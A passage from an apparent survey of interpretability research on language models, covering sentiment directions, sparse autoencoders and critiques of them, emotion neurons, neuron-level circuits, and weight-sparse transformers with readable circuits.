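new x = x - (x · d) d + (y · d) d

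- x is the stream for one text.
- y is the stream for a text with the opposite sentiment.
- d is the sentiment direction, with a length of 1.

The dot marks the amount of a vector that lies along d. The formula removes that amount from x and inserts the amount from y. This table shows how often the change reversed the sentiment that Pythia-1.4b predicted:

| How the direction was found | Template reviews (% reversed) | Treebank phrases (% reversed) |
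|---|---|---|
| Trained to reverse predictions | 100 | 53.5 |
| Logistic regression | 86.4 | 16.8 |
| k-means | 72.7 | 14.8 |
| Chosen at random | 0 | 0.6 |

Training selected that direction for its effect on similar template reviews, so the 100% is less impressive than it looks. But changing only one layer along that direction also reversed more than half of the predictions on real phrases from film reviews. The two directions that merely separated positive from negative adjectives had much smaller effects on real phrases. As with Bau and colleagues' translation neurons, being able to read a concept from part of a network was a poor guide to how well that part controlled it.

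In the published version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), the researchers also removed the direction from Pythia-2.8b at every word and in every layer as the model ran. They used only reviews that the model had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. It fell to 62% on Treebank sentences and to 57% on the longer IMDB reviews, where guessing would give 50%. Removing random directions changed accuracy on the Treebank by less than 1%.

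Nobody had reported this kind of test for the 2017 sentiment neuron. It shows that the model relies heavily on the direction, but the rest of the stream may still contain information about sentiment. A new classifier might find some there, as Donnelly and Roegiest's classifier found some without the sentiment neuron.

The model also stored a summary of sentiment at punctuation marks. Removing the direction only at commas lowered Treebank accuracy to 82%. Replacing the entire stream at commas with an average lowered it to 81%, so nearly all the information the model used there lay along this direction. OpenAI had similarly noticed that the sentiment neuron in its LSTM shifted at the ends of phrases and sentences.

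Tigges and colleagues then looked for MLP neurons in the small GPT-2 model whose output vectors pointed along the sentiment direction. Most had little in common with it, but a few matched strongly and had readable roles:

- Neuron 1605 in layer 3 is active on "hesitate" after a negation, as in "I would not hesitate".
- Neuron 671 in layer 5 is active on negative words after contractions such as "didn't".
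- Neuron 828 in layer 6 seems to be active on words such as "however" after something negative.
- Neuron 1237 in layer 6 is active on "but" after "not bad".

Tigges and colleagues traced the "hesitate" neuron's input to several earlier components, including an attention head that attends from "hesitate" to a preceding "not" but not to a preceding "always". They call these examples anecdotal, and suggest that single neurons detect particular constructions and add the result to a shared direction. In OpenAI's LSTM, by contrast, the running total of sentiment was easy to read from one unit.

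### Sparse autoencoders and their critics

Tigges and colleagues knew which concept they wanted. Sparse autoencoders, which Brinkmann and colleagues used to control grammar, look for useful directions without being given any concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives two reasons for preferring them to single neurons, which are that neurons are often polysemantic and that there is little reason for features to line up with the coordinates of the residual stream. The usual design learns two things together:

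f = ReLU(W x + b)

x ≈ f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + ...

- x is a vector of the model's activations.
- f is a longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero.
- W and b are the weights and constants that compute f.
- d_1, d_2 and so on are the learned directions.

Training minimizes the error in rebuilding x plus, in the basic design, an L1 penalty on the feature strengths. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), researchers at Anthropic used this method to extract a large number of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. Many researchers then adopted such features, instead of neurons, as their basic unit of analysis.

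However, part of the sparsity comes from the penalty, as it did with the L1 probes that found the sentiment neuron. An autoencoder trained with this penalty will describe activations with a few active features whether or not the model computes with them.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data made from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

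They then trained autoencoders on real activations while holding either the feature directions or the pattern of active features to random values. These are the scores on three common tests:

| Test | Random baseline | Fully trained autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting labels from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour | 0.73 | 0.72 |

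The baselines did almost as well as the trained features. These tests therefore can't show that trained features are meaningful, though the result doesn't prove that they are meaningless. Neurons need a similar comparison, because a sparse probe can often find a few useful neurons among thousands even if those neurons have no special role in the network.

### Emotion neurons and emotion circuits

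Recent work on emotion continues the search for sentiment with finer categories. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes 171 representations of emotion concepts, including curiosity, frustration and desperation, that researchers at Anthropic found in the company's model Claude. These representations are abstract features, not single neurons, and they affect what the model writes. Goldenberg and Gross accept this influence but point out that emotion in people also changes attention, motivation and the speed of decisions.

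Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, did look at neurons. They asked Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to respond to everyday events with one of six emotions, such as anger or sadness, and found a direction for each emotion in each layer. They scored every MLP neuron by how far it moved the residual stream in that direction:

contribution of neuron j = n_j × (o_j · d)

The researchers set the highest-scoring neurons in each layer to zero. Zeroing two to four per layer caused most of the damage, and zeroing up to 128 per layer added little more. The effect therefore seems concentrated in perhaps a hundred neurons across the model's 28 layers.

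But they measured damage as the loss of strength along the emotion directions, and they had selected the neurons for adding to that strength, so some loss was inevitable. The text that the model writes is a better test. Adding the emotion directions produced the intended emotion 91.22% of the time, adjusting the neurons and attention heads together did so 99.65% of the time, and asking the model for the emotion did so 98.96% of the time. If each of the 480 test events appeared once with each emotion, adjusting the neurons and heads failed 10 times and asking failed 30 times.

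Switching off emotion neurons has had puzzling effects on a model's ability to recognise emotions in text. According to Wang and colleagues, an earlier study by Lee and colleagues found small or inconsistent effects. In *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected the 1% of MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose activity was most concentrated on particular emotions, which would be about 4,600 neurons. Fixing the neurons for an emotion at zero made the model better at recognising five of the six emotions, by 1.2 to 7.9 percentage points, and worse at recognising surprise.

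They suggest that other parts of the model compensate when neurons are removed completely, so they tried weakening neurons instead. They chose a different set, the 10% of neurons with the largest difference in activity between texts with and without the emotion. Weakening these lowered accuracy by 7.9 to 14.3 points for all six emotions.

However, the method weakens the neurons more strongly whenever accuracy on a separate development set fails to fall, so it will usually end up reducing accuracy. The falls are real, since they also appeared on test data that wasn't used to adjust the strength, but they are evidence about emotion neurons only if weakening other neurons in the same way reduces accuracy less. A tenth of all MLP neurons is also far more than the single unit of 2017.

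### Tracing circuits through neurons again

The case for returning to neurons comes mainly from studies of circuits, the parts of a model that together produce a particular behaviour. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies did not compare neurons fairly with autoencoder features, because they used the outputs of MLP layers. A layer's output is the sum of its neurons' vectors and has the same arbitrary coordinates as the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations instead.

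They tested Llama 3.1 8B on agreement, with phrases such as "The secretaries near the cars". To find a circuit, they estimated how much each unit contributed to the model's preference for the correct verb, and kept those that contributed most. They then replaced all the other units with their average values and calculated:

faithfulness = (m_C - m_0) / (m_M - m_0)

- m_M is the intact model's score for the correct verb minus its score for the wrong one.
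- m_C is the same difference when only the circuit is left.
- m_0 is the difference when every unit has its average value.

If the three differences are 4, 3.8 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.95. The researchers also ran the reverse test, removing only the circuit, which should destroy the preference if the circuit is complete.

Using neuron activations instead of layer outputs made the circuits about 100 times smaller. RelP, a better method of estimating contributions, closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. The figure of 200 counts one neuron at two word positions as two, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

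Two hundred is still many more than the two number units in the English LSTM. The tests also differ. Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose removal did severe damage, while Arora and colleagues looked for a set that could produce nearly the whole effect. Short template sentences are among the easiest material for a circuit study, and each of the four sentence types had only 40 test pairs.

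In a harder task, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had to name the capital of the state that contains a given city. For Dallas, the method found 257 important neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. For five of the six groups, changing the group's activations changed the model's answer. Suppressing the Texas group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states.

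One neuron in layer 23 had a consistent role across the 50 questions. The researchers could make the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases by scaling this neuron's activation to between zero and twice its original value. These changes are much smaller than the value of -50 that Bau and colleagues needed for Chinese tense, so the result is better evidence of what the neuron normally does. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example are weaker evidence, since people selected them from 257 for making sense.

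Arora and colleagues recommend trying neurons before training an autoencoder, which adds reconstruction errors and can split one concept across several features. They acknowledge that a fairly complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

### Training transformers to have readable neurons

OpenAI tried changing the model instead of the method of analysis. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

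Like the gates in an LSTM, this makes neurons and coordinates more likely to carry one feature each. To read a feature that lies on one coordinate of the residual stream, a neuron needs one weight. If the feature is rotated by 45 degrees over two coordinates, the neuron needs two weights, and if it is spread over 1,000 coordinates, the neuron needs 1,000. A model limited to few weights can't read many features that are spread so widely.

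Gao and colleagues measured the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks. At the same level of performance, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, so the model depended on these few parts.

One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, single or double, which recalls the quotation cells of 2015. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections. In the first layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type to the end of the string. Karpathy's LSTM cell had to hold its value through every character of a quotation, but a transformer can look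 back at the opening mark when closing the string.

Another circuit counts how deeply a list is nested. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, so the researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Leavitt and Morcos had asked for risky predictions of this kind. The evidence is limited, because the researchers chose the three circuits they studied closely for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day on each. Only some of the neurons had the same meaning throughout the training text.

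*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the search from neurons to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in the ordinary transformers tested for comparison.

The main drawback of sparse models is that they take a great deal of compute to train and run for what they can do, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As an alternative, they have begun training sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned "bridges" that translate the activations of one into those of the other, but the results are preliminary.
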